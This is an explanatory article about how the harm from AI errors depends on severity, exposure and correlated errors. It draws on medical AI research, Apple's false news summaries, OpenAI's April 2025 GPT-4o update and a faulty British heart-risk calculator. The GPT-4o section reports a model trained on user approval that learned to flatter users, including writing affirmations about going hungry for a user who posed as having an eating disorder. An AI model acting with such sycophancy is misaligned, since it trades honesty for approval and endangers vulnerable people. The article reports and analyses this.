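# How the consequences of AI errors vary with stakes and with the number of people affected

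## How severity, exposure and shared errors combine

An artificial intelligence (AI) system makes an error when its output is wrong for the person whose case it handles. The harm an error does to each person varies independently of the number of people it affects. For example, a streaming service can suggest films that millions of viewers dislike, while a hospital program can suggest a dose of blood thinner that causes a fatal bleed in a single patient. Much of the research concerns medicine, where hospitals record outcomes and doctors' mistakes provide a standard of comparison.

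Writers on medical AI often claim that a doctor's mistake harms one patient, while a faulty model can harm thousands. This claim combines two separate ideas: that software handles more people than any one doctor, and that its errors tend to affect many of them for the same reason.

### The claim and its later forms

*Risks and remedies for artificial intelligence in health care*, a 2019 report by the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price for the Brookings Institution, an American policy institute, lists ways medical AI could injure people, such as recommending the wrong drug or missing a tumour on a scan. Price acknowledged that medical error already injures many patients without AI, but argued that a problem in a widely used system "might result in injuries to thousands of patients", whereas one provider's error injures a limited number. He presented this as a possibility and cited no actual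 case. He also warned against the "nirvana fallacy" of comparing a new option with perfection instead of with the care patients get now.

In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) described a fault they called insensitivity to impact. Developers commonly train diagnostic models to be right as often as possible, which treats a missed cancer as no worse than a needless biopsy. The paper's example was an experiment that compared a model with expert dermatologists. Both had trouble telling benign from malignant moles, but the doctors over-diagnosed cancer out of caution. This lowered their apparent accuracy but made them safer. In *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, Challen (2019) pointed out that the model classified skin disease better than the clinicians overall but missed more of the malignant cases. He proposed weighing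 the harm of each kind of mistake during training. He also cited Isabel, a diagnostic program with a "can't miss" category that moves dangerous conditions up its list of suggestions.

Some later papers state the claim more bluntly. According to *Integrating enterprise risk management to address AI‐related risks in healthcare*, hospitals can contain the damage from a malfunction in a traditional system, while the failure of a highly integrated AI system can be catastrophic. Sánchez (2026) argues more precisely in *Augmentation or erosion?* that an undetected model failure occurs at the population level and that no individual act of verification can correct it. The claim's repetition across papers is weak evidence for it, though. In *Trustworthy and ethical AI-enabled cardiovascular care*, Mooghali, Stroud and colleagues (2024) reviewed 145 publications on AI in heart care and found 24 that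 mentioned the risk of patient harm, including harm "on a massive scale". Only 22 of the 145 were original research, and most of the rest were reviews and commentaries.

### Four factors

Testing the claim takes a few fixed terms. *Exposure* is the number of people whose case a system handles, and the *error rate* is the share of those people for whom the output is wrong. *Severity* is how bad the harm to one person is if somebody acts on a wrong output, including whether anyone can undo it. With one more factor these give the harm to expect on average:

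**expected harm = exposure × error rate × chance that someone acts on the error × average severity**

Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law scholar quoted by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, similarly advises hospitals to ask first how likely an output is to be wrong, and then how wrong it might be.

Two invented examples show how severity can outweigh exposure and error rate. Suppose a film service has ten million users and gives one in five of them a bad suggestion. If half of those people watch the film, a million evenings are wasted. Now suppose a dosing program handles 10,000 patients and gets 1% of the doses wrong. If pharmacists and nurses catch three in four of those 100 errors, 25 patients receive a wrong dose. The film service has a thousand times the exposure and twenty times the error rate, but few people would call it the more dangerous product.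 Multiplying these figures doesn't determine how many wasted evenings equal one fatal bleed, so someone has to choose a unit of severity. Even then, an average in that unit can hide a single death among many mild upsets.

Medical researchers have such units. In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) used the grades that the American insurance industry gives to injuries in malpractice claims. They counted grades 6 to 9 as serious. Losing an eye or a single limb is grade 6, blindness or paraplegia is grade 7, quadriplegia is grade 8 and death is grade 9.

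*Stakes* are the severity of the harm that a wrong output could cause, which depends on how the model is used. A parent might ask the same chatbot for a film recommendation and for a child's dose of paracetamol. The chance of a wrong answer may be the same for both, but a wrong dose could do much more harm. Exposure can be very large whether the stakes are low or high. More than 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT for health information, according to an OpenAI analysis cited by the patient-safety organisation ECRI. If one in a thousand of them received a wrong answer (an illustrative rate), that would be more than 40,000 people a day.

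An error rate depends on what counts as an error. A model's *target* is the quantity its developers built it to predict, which may differ from what its users care about. Sánchez recounts an audit of a commercial program that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical spending. The program predicted spending accurately, but American hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so it passed over many Black patients who needed help. When the auditors replaced spending with a direct measure of illness in a simulation, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

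The remaining factor, the chance that someone acts on the error, is the easiest to overlook. Much medical AI is *clinical decision support*, software that gives clinicians a risk score, alert, diagnosis or recommendation about a particular patient. The clinician serves as a *human check*, someone who can notice and correct a wrong output before it causes harm. Acting on an error includes doing nothing, as when a doctor sends a patient home because the software missed a tumour.

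An AI's errors can mislead the people who check its output. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Readers can also be misled when an AI fails to flag a cancer. In a small study of ten British breast-screening readers, median sensitivity to cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without the software and 39% with it. Both experiments contained far more errors than a working system would make, so they show that the effect can be large but don't measure its size in an ordinary clinic.

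It is less clear whether clinicians defer to software more than to colleagues. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* draws on interviews with 22 professionals, 17 of whom worried about AI giving wrong answers confidently. One, a consultant surgeon, contrasted this with how a junior doctor sounds when unsure. But Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same bad advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert.

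Good checks can prevent almost all errors from causing harm. *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, a study of an AI tool that screens colon biopsies, concludes that a higher error rate may cause no harm to patients if the surrounding system has protections that catch the mistakes. A hospital can therefore learn rather little about harm from an error rate published without a description of those protections.

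### Ten thousand patients, one hundred errors

None of the four factors measures whether errors are isolated or shared. An *isolated error* is a mistake in one case that doesn't make mistakes in other cases more likely. A *shared error* is a single fault that gives the wrong output to everyone with the same relevant features, such as the same diagnosis.

If a system serves 10,000 patients with an error rate of 1%, the expected number of errors is 100. Those errors could occur in at least three ways. Each patient could face an independent 1% risk. The system could fail for all 100 patients who have one particular condition and for no one else. Or it could have a 99% chance of working perfectly and a 1% chance of failing for all 10,000 patients, as might happen after a bad software update. The standard deviation in the table is the usual measure of how far a total varies from its average.

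| Pattern | Average number of errors | Standard deviation | Whom the errors hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 100 | about 10 | Anyone, at random |
| One condition | 100 | 0 | All 100 patients with the condition and nobody else |
| All or nothing | 100 | about 995 | Usually nobody; once in a hundred times, everybody |

The one-condition pattern can easily arise by accident. Suppose 100 of 10,000 moles are cancerous. A program that called every mole benign would be 99% accurate and would miss every cancer. This is an extreme case of insensitivity to impact, and the overall error rate is the same 1% as for a program whose errors were scattered and harmless.

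*Error correlation*, written ρ (rho), measures how much more likely an error in one case becomes once another case is known to be wrong. At 0 the cases are independent, at 1 they all fail together, and a system can fall anywhere in between. If the error rate is p, the chance of an error in a second case, given one in the first, is p + ρ(1−p).

The spread follows in a few steps. Score each patient 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. Each score has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of p(1−p), and N patients contribute N times that. Each patient also pairs with N−1 others, and every such pairing adds ρp(1−p), because correlated scores rise and fall together. The sum is:

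**variance of the number of errors = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]**

With N = 10,000 and p = 0.01, the part before the bracket equals 99. At ρ = 0 the bracket is 1 and the standard deviation is the square root of 99, or about 10. At ρ = 1 the bracket is 10,000 and the standard deviation is about 995.

Even a small correlation greatly increases the spread in the number of errors. With a correlation of 0.01, one known error raises the risk for the next patient only from 1% to about 2%, yet the bracket becomes almost 101 and the standard deviation about 100, ten times the figure for independent errors. An example gives nearly the same standard deviation. Suppose the 10,000 patients have 100 different conditions, with 100 patients to each, and the model has a 1% chance of mishandling any given condition completely. It still makes 100 errors on average, but there is a 37% chance that it makes none, and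 when it does fail, it usually fails for 100, 200 or 300 patients.

The difference between independent and correlated errors grows with the number of people exposed. Among a million patients, independent errors at a 1% rate would average 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 100, so the total is predictable to within a few per cent. With ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 9,950, nearly as large as the average. Unlike independent errors, correlated ones do not even out as the number of patients grows, and this is the sound part of the worry about widely used software.

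Correlation does not change the expected number of errors, which is 100 in all three patterns. The expected harm is also the same if people act on the errors equally often and suffer equally from each. But each error can do more harm when many happen at once. For example, a hospital that can treat ten patients who received a wrong dose may be unable to treat a thousand on the same afternoon.

The one-condition row shows that a shared fault changes who bears the errors, which the variance formula leaves out. Once a fault definitely exists and the number of patients with the condition is fixed, the total number of wrong answers is certain. If errors are scattered, every patient has a 1% risk of a wrong answer. The shared fault instead gives wrong answers to all 100 patients with the condition and to none of the other 9,900.

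Shared errors can also be easier or harder to find and repair than scattered ones. Suppose 50 doctors divide the 10,000 patients equally. Each doctor then has 200 patients, about two of whom have the mishandled condition, and so sees about two wrong outputs. Scattered errors would look the same to each doctor. An analyst who pools all the records and sorts them by diagnosis can see the difference, because one diagnosis has an error rate of 100%. The first careful check of any patient exposes an all-or-nothing failure, and a quick halt can keep most of the 10,000 from receiving a wrong output.

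Once someone discovers a shared error, one correction to the software can end it everywhere, while isolated mistakes with separate causes need separate fixes. The correction is not always simple. Challen and colleagues point out that if regulators withdraw a drug, for example, engineers can edit a program of explicit rules by hand, but a system that learns from past records has no records of the new practice to learn from.

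### How much harm doctors' errors do

The claim about thousands of patients compares one doctor with a program that may assist thousands of doctors. A fair comparison would use the same number of patients for both, and doctors across a whole country also make many mistakes.

Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated that misdiagnosis of dangerous diseases kills or permanently disables 795,000 people in the United States each year, of whom 371,000 die. Their method resembles the expected-harm formula. For stroke, they multiplied 952,000 annual cases by a 17.5% rate of missed or delayed diagnosis to get about 166,000 errors, and multiplied the same cases by a 9.8% rate of serious harm to get about 94,000 people harmed. They did this for 15 diseases and then extrapolated to the rest. The plausible range for the total is 598,000 to 1,023,000, and a stricter count of cases lowered the estimate to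 549,000. They did not include harm from over-diagnosis or unnecessary testing.

The lower figure is probably nearer the truth. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, an editorial in the journal that published the estimate, prefer it because the main analysis treats a missed secondary diagnosis as no less harmful than a missed primary one. They identify the weakest input as the average share of diagnostic errors that end in serious harm, 30.8%, which every calculation uses and which comes from 374 harms in five studies. Two of those studies asked physicians to recall an error, and disasters are easier to remember. Another relied on voluntary incident reports, which probably miss serious cases. They also advise writing that errors contributed to these harms, since some of the patients would have died anyway. They still accept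 that about half a million people a year suffer serious harm to which a diagnostic error contributed.

Other counts differ because they define error differently. Sánchez cites an estimate that 5.08% of American adults in outpatient care, about 12 million people a year, experience a diagnostic error, most of them presumably without lasting damage. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports that a review of hospital records found errors in 52 of 347 patients, or 15%, with major harm in five. For emergency departments, *Framing diagnostic error* repeats an estimate by Newman-Toker's group that 5.7% of visits involve an error and 0.3% lead to serious preventable harm. *Online public response to emergency department diagnostic error report* records that ten leading emergency-medicine organisations wrote to object to that work, questioning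 the sources and the reading of the data in the group's 2022 report.

Misdiagnosis causes a large amount of serious harm nationally because Americans make more than a billion healthcare visits a year. Newman-Toker and colleagues put the risk of serious harm from misdiagnosis at under 0.1% per visit, but over that many visits the harm can reach hundreds of thousands of cases even if the errors have no common cause.

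Doctors' mistakes are also unevenly spread across diseases. In the same estimates, doctors miss or delay the diagnosis in 62.1% of spinal abscesses and 1.5% of heart attacks. Human errors are therefore only roughly "isolated", though this pattern falls well short of a fault that causes errors for everyone with a condition. Experiments have since measured the extent to which doctors, and different models, fail the same people.

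The decision to adopt a system should depend on its *net harm*, the harm that occurs with the system minus the harm that would occur without it. Suppose doctors working alone misdiagnose 2% of 10,000 patients at random, or 200 people. With a new program, the total falls to 100, but those 100 are all the patients with one particular condition. If each error does equal damage, net harm is negative and the program is an improvement. However, doctors working alone would have misdiagnosed only about two of the patients with that condition.

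## Low-stakes errors that reach many people: Apple's news summaries and a ChatGPT update

Errors in consumer software can reach millions of people within days and do most of them little harm. Examples include errors in the news summaries that Apple suspended in January 2025 and in the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew that April. The ChatGPT update also reached people for whom a bad answer could be dangerous.

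### False headlines on iPhones

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple's phones and computers, can condense several notifications into one short alert. Apple released it in the UK on 11 December 2024. Within days, a summary under the BBC's name stated that Luigi Mangione, who was charged with murdering the American insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024) pointed out that Mangione had not shot himself and was in a Pennsylvania prison.

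The feature also misreported other publishers' stories. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted on his blog that it had shortened a New York Times headline about an International Criminal Court warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested", although nobody had arrested him. According to Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story*, further alerts said that Luke Littler had won the world darts final before he had played it, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

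The BBC complained to Apple, saying that audiences must be able to trust anything published in the BBC's name, including notifications. Apple declined to comment, according to Silicon UK's *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines*. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders asked Apple to remove the feature, calling the technology "too immature to produce reliable information", according to Silicon UK's *Journalism Group Calls On Apple To Remove AI Feature*.

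As Willison understood it, a small language model on each phone wrote the summaries, so no editor saw a summary before the reader did. Phones running the same model would share its tendency to garble headlines, but each summary presumably also depended on which alerts that phone had received. The errors were probably correlated, then, but not identical. It is unknown how many people saw any one of the false headlines.

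The reported harm was mainly to trust. Cult of Mac's *Apple faces pressure to drop AI news summaries after false headline* recounts a warning from Reporters Without Borders about damage to news outlets' credibility and to the public's access to reliable news. Tom's Guide's *Apple faces criticism after shockingly bad Apple Intelligence headline errors* claims that the false report about Mangione spread rapidly on social media. Most readers were probably confused for only a minute, but a false report of a suicide attempt or of someone's sexuality could badly distress that person or their family.

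Apple turned off the summaries for all news and entertainment apps in mid-January 2025, about five weeks after the UK launch. Errors continued in the meantime. The alert about Littler came around the time of the darts final in early January, roughly three weeks after the BBC's first complaint.

The summaries returned in July 2025 in a test version of Apple's iOS 26 phone software. AppleInsider reported that news had become a separate option with a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* also describes a way to report a bad summary. Making news summaries optional may reduce the number of people who see them, and the warning leaves readers to check for errors themselves. Neither change makes the summaries more accurate, and heise online's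 *AI summaries reactivated* found that some of the new summaries were still confusing.

### How a training change made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too much, which AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT at 500 million a week. Fewer may have used the faulty version, because it was in service for only a few days.

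A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company trains such a model. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior.

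The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 on the main signal and 9 on approval. If the main signal makes up 90% of the rating and approval the other 10%, the honest answer is rated higher, by 7.7 to 6.3. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer is rated higher, by 7.2 to 6.8. Training would then favour flattery, although nobody intended it.

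The ChatGPT update had a problem similar to that of the hospital program that predicted spending instead of illness. Users' immediate approval is easy to record, but it only partly matches what they need. In its first account, OpenAI said that it gave too much weight to short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI tested the update before release, with mostly good results, but none of the tests that informed the launch decision specifically measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, though the company also checked answers about suicide and health. It then ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users. The group seemed to like the update. This was weak reassurance, because such tests rely partly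 on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that has learned to flatter users for approval will score well on them.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company's measurements looked good and it released the update. It later called this "the wrong call". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model whose goals clearly differed from those OpenAI wanted.

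Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the written instructions that the model receives along with each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because the company was trying to keep ChatGPT stable. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI had an earlier version to return to and ran the model on servers it controlled, so users didn't have to install anything.

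### The same flattery at different stakes

If ChatGPT overpraises someone's birthday poem, that person loses little except an honest opinion. The same tendency is dangerous when a person wants approval for self-harm. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, relays a Bloomberg report that a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about going hungry, and ChatGPT wrote them.

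Those stakes can rise without any change to the software. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites a survey in which three in ten adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. A company can therefore test a product for one set of uses and later find that customers are using it for others.

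Stakes can also differ between two people who type the same words. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that an ordinary-looking request may mean something else when it follows signs of distress. OpenAI has trained a model to write short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 50% in its tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it does not give the starting rate.

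### How many people in crisis use ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how often users show signs of a crisis, but gave only percentages and no total number of users. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, cited these percentages alongside the OpenAI chief executive's figure of 800 million weekly users. By February 2026 the total had passed 900 million, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

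| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The Decoder published the figures for 800 million users, and NPR calculated the 1.35 million for suicidal planning. The last column assumes that the percentages stayed the same as ChatGPT grew, which nobody has shown. The rows also overlap, because one person can show several signs, so adding them would count some people more than once.

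Any system that searches for rare events also produces false alarms. Suppose 500 people in a million are in crisis, and a detector finds 450 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It will flag about 1,450 people, or 0.145% of the total, and fewer than a third of them will be in crisis. OpenAI says it tolerates some false positives and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

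These figures estimate how many people showed possible signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT. They don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition, and some of those people would have been in crisis anyway. The figures also don't measure how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI says updates cut unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but gives no overall rate for ordinary use. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on the subject, 91% of GPT-5's responses met the company's standard, up from 77% for an earlier version. OpenAI chose those conversations because models were likely to fail them, so multiplying the 9% failure rate by 1.2 million people would not give a sound estimate of harm.

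OpenAI's updates of February and May 2026 contain no new estimate of the number of users in crisis, but hospital records now provide some independent evidence. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 people, or 0.013%, whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. The chatbot appeared to amplify existing symptoms in 18 of them and to set off symptoms in three who had been healthy.

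Of the 28 interactions, 24 entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. This fits the suspicion that sycophancy contributed, but chatbot use was also growing, and the researchers say their design cannot establish causation. They describe their 0.013% as converging with OpenAI's 0.07%, but the comparison is not very informative because the first is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years and the second is a share of all ChatGPT users in one week. Doctors who never asked about chatbots would also have recorded no cases.

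*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a plausible mechanism in which a user's existing vulnerability interacts with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements to encourage delusions. But *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of research on patients' use of chatbots, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

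Complaints about GPT-4o continued after the April 2025 rollback. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report that counted at least 13 lawsuits over harm allegedly involving the model. The Journal also linked at least seven suicides to long ChatGPT conversations, though this does not prove that the conversations caused the deaths. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o and says that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds. It has also introduced Trusted Contact, which lets an adult user name someone for the company to notify if the user may need support.

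### Whether many small harms can outweigh a grave one

Suppose a company has time to correct only one of two faults. One will show a false headline to ten million people, each of whom will lose a minute to confusion, or about 19 years in total. The other will lead one person in a mental health crisis to their death. Philosophers disagree about whether such a total matters morally, and the expected-harm formula cannot settle the question because using it already means assuming that harms can be added.

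Alastair Norcross defends adding up small harms. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), he argued that some finite number of mild headaches would be worse than one death. He gave the example of a lower national speed limit, which would save lives, and much of whose downside would be inconvenience to drivers. Most people still think it acceptable to leave the limit where it is, which suggests that they already let enough small inconveniences outweigh some deaths.

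Norcross also argued from death to headaches in small steps. One death seems less bad than a great many people each suffering a slightly lesser harm, such as a severe disability. That seems less bad than even more people suffering something a little milder, and after enough steps the harm is only a headache. If every step is right, and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, some number of headaches must be worse than the death. On this view, a large enough audience of confused readers would take priority over one life, though ten million may be too few.

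T. M. Scanlon rejected this kind of addition in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagined a man called Jones, trapped by fallen equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon held that the station should do so however many people are watching. In his theory, an act must be justifiable to each person it affects, and a person can object only on behalf of an individual. Each viewer would lose at most fifteen minutes of football, and no one would experience the viewers' combined loss.

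The same reasoning applies to the headline, because each reader loses one minute rather than 19 years. The company should therefore save the person in crisis, however many people read the headline.

Risk makes Scanlon's position harder to apply. Building television transmitters injures some workers, yet better reception for many viewers seems to justify building them. Scanlon replied that such projects are acceptable partly because the builders take precautions and the workers can choose whether to accept the danger. A chatbot company could offer a similar defence for risks that remain after careful testing. The defence is much weaker once the company knows that a fault endangers people in crisis, who may not know about the risk and so cannot choose to accept it.

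Alex Voorhoeve took a middle position in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). He allowed smaller harms to add up, but only if each is serious enough compared with the gravest harm at issue. To test this, he imagined one person who can either avoid the smaller harm or save a stranger from the greater one. If it would be wrong for that person to put themselves first, the smaller harm doesn't count against the greater one, however many people face it. Saving enough people from being permanently bedridden can therefore outweigh preventing one death, but sparing any number of people a very minor harm cannot. A minute's confusion, for example, would not count against a death but might count against one person's bad afternoon.

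An awkward consequence of this position is that an option the company does not choose can change its choice between two others. Suppose one fault would kill one person, another would cause 1,000 people to lose a hand, and a third would break a million people's arms. Suppose also that a broken arm is serious enough to count against a lost hand but not against a death, and that a lost hand does count against a death. If the company can fix only the hand fault or the arm fault, it should prevent the million broken arms. If fixing the fatal fault is a third option, the broken arms no longer count, and the company should save the hands instead. Voorhoeve accepted this result because he held that whether a claim counts depends on the claims competing with it.

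The real headlines could have done Nadal or Mangione's family much more harm than a minute's confusion. All three philosophers could count a serious loss to one of those people. Wider distrust of the news is harder for Scanlon to include, since it may harm a whole society while affecting each reader very little.

GPT-4o's flattery mildly pleased some users but put others at risk. OpenAI's A/B test in effect added up many small preferences, but it did not measure grave harm to someone in crisis. On Norcross's view, that harm must be counted, but enough mild pleasure could in principle outweigh it and justify the update. On Scanlon's and Voorhoeve's views, no number of pleased users could make up for it.

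## A faulty heart-risk calculator in British general practice, 2009–2016

A fault in software that estimated patients' heart risk went uncorrected in British general practice for up to seven years, whereas OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of ChatGPT after about five days. While the fault remained, doctors used the software's results to help decide who should take long-term medication.

The software ran QRISK2, a statistical model that estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Researchers built it in 2008 from the records of 355 general practices and tested it on records from 364 others, according to *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* *Maternal Cardiovascular Risk Assessment 3-to-11 Years Postpartum* lists the model's inputs, which include age, smoking, blood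 pressure, cholesterol and diagnoses such as diabetes, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and rheumatoid arthritis. General practitioners (GPs) use the score to decide whether to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol and makes heart attacks and strokes less likely. QRISK2 is far simpler than a chatbot, but it is very widely used to support clinical decisions.

The errors arose in SystmOne, a medical records system whose British developer, TPP, had adapted QRISK2 to run inside it. QRISK2 itself worked properly when it received correct information, and it predicted what its users cared about, unlike the hospital program that predicted spending.

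### How correct records produced wrong scores

GPs' computers store diagnoses as short codes. QRISK2 used a set of codes called Read 2, while SystmOne used another called CTV3, so TPP had to match each code in one set to its equivalent in the other. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that the calculator lacked some codes and that mistakes in the matching made the problem worse.

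In an invented example, a GP correctly records that a woman has rheumatoid arthritis, which raises her risk. If the matching table has no entry for that code, the calculator scores her as if she did not have the disease and shows 9% instead of 11%. If the table instead matches the code for a harmless joint complaint to rheumatoid arthritis, people with that complaint get scores that are too high. In both cases the patient's record is right, and the error is shared, because it recurs for everyone with the same code.

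David Geddes explained in *In full*, a letter NHS England sent to practices in June 2016, that the errors arose when SystmOne filled in the calculator from a patient's record, or when a practice used the scores to search for patients at risk. A doctor who cleared the form and typed in the details bypassed the matching table and got a correct score. Users of the public website, qrisk.org, also enter everything by hand, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, confirmed in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA investigates problems with cardiovascular risk calculator used in GP practices* (2016) that the website was unaffected.

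Some of the errors dated from 2009, a year after QRISK2 appeared. A wrong entry in a table stays wrong until somebody changes it, and a doctor couldn't tell from a score of 9% that it should be 11%. A later heart attack or stroke wouldn't expose the mistake either, because about nine in every hundred people with a correct score of 9% also have one. To catch the error, a GP would have had to compare the form with the patient's record, which is the work that filling in the form automatically was meant to save.

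### Counting the patients

In May 2016 Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported that practices were receiving lists of about 20 patients for each partner (a GP who co-owns the practice). The lists went back only to October 2015. Practice Index, a website for practice managers, reported about 20 patients per practice, or some 50,000 in all. The per-practice figure was probably a misreading, since one practice can have several partners.

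In June TPP put the total at 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. By March 2017 NHS England's figure was closer to 300,000, according to Pulse.

These totals seem to count people whose treatment needed a review, and the number with a wrong score may have been larger. Grant Ingrams, who helped lead the IT work of the British Medical Association's GP committee, told Pulse that the fault affected everyone who had received a QRISK score. Calculating the error rate would require knowing how many scores SystmOne produced over those seven years. That number was probably large, since GPs across all records systems used QRISK2 8 million times in 2023/24, according to Pulse's *Ongoing QRISK calculator saga impacting patient safety and GP workload, BMA warns*.

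### Why a small error matters only near a threshold

A wrong score is most likely to change a patient's treatment when it puts them on the wrong side of a threshold. Until 2014, the threshold for offering a statin was a ten-year risk of 20%. NICE, which issues treatment guidance for the health service in England, then lowered it to 10%. The invented scores below show how an error of two percentage points could affect treatment under each threshold.

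| Correct score | Score shown | Effect with a 20% threshold | Effect with a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 19% | Patient misses the offer of a statin | None |
| 14% | 12% | None | None |
| 11% | 9% | None | Patient misses the offer of a statin |
| 9% | 11% | None | Patient gets an unnecessary offer |

NHS England used the thresholds to decide whom GPs should see first. Geddes passed on advice from two of its national clinical directors, Matt Kearney and Huon Gray, who gave top priority to untreated patients whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more, and to untreated patients who had a condition that called for statins whatever their score. The second group was untreated patients who had moved from below 10% to between 10% and 20%, and the third was people on statins whose score had fallen below 10%. The last group was people with untreated high blood pressure whose score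 had risen to 20% or more, the level at which NICE recommended blood-pressure drugs for milder cases too.

Digital Health reported that TPP expected the error to have pushed only a "handful" of patients across a threshold. This seems inconsistent with lists of 100 patients per practice, since nearly everyone in the four priority groups had crossed a threshold. The difference probably arose because the new scores used each patient's latest details. Someone who scored 8% in 2010 could reach 12% by 2016 by growing older, even if the first score was right.

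A missed statin prescription also tends to matter less to a patient near a threshold, with a risk of 11%, for example, than to one at 30%. *Factors predicting statin prescribing for primary prevention* (Finnikin, Willis and colleagues, 2021) explains that the expected benefit of a statin grows with a patient's risk, while its possible harms and its cost do not.

QRISK2 scores are imprecise even when calculated correctly. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Using Framingham, ASSIGN and QRISK2* found that QRISK2 overstated ten-year risk by an average of 2.2 percentage points in people aged 65 and over, compared with the researchers' own estimates from patient records. The coding fault may have changed many scores by no more than that. Geddes called the average difference between old and new scores relatively small but gave no figure.

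### Low average risk and harm in both directions

The MHRA (2016) judged the overall risk to the affected patients to be low, but published no calculation to support this. Ingrams told Pulse that there was "potential harm both ways". A patient whose risk the software had underestimated might have gone without a statin and had a stroke, while one whose risk it had overestimated might have taken a statin needlessly and suffered a side effect. His colleague William Beeby worried that news of the fault would lead some patients to stop taking statins.

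Both judgements can be right, because a low average risk can still mean many heart attacks among a quarter of a million people. Suppose, for illustration, that the fault left 1% of 265,000 patients, or 2,650 people, wrongly untreated, and that a statin would have cut each person's ten-year risk from 10% to 7.5%. Within ten years, 265 of them would have a heart attack or stroke without treatment, compared with about 199 with it, so the fault would cause about 66 heart attacks or strokes. That is about one for every 4,000 of the 265,000 patients, which a regulator could fairly call a low risk.

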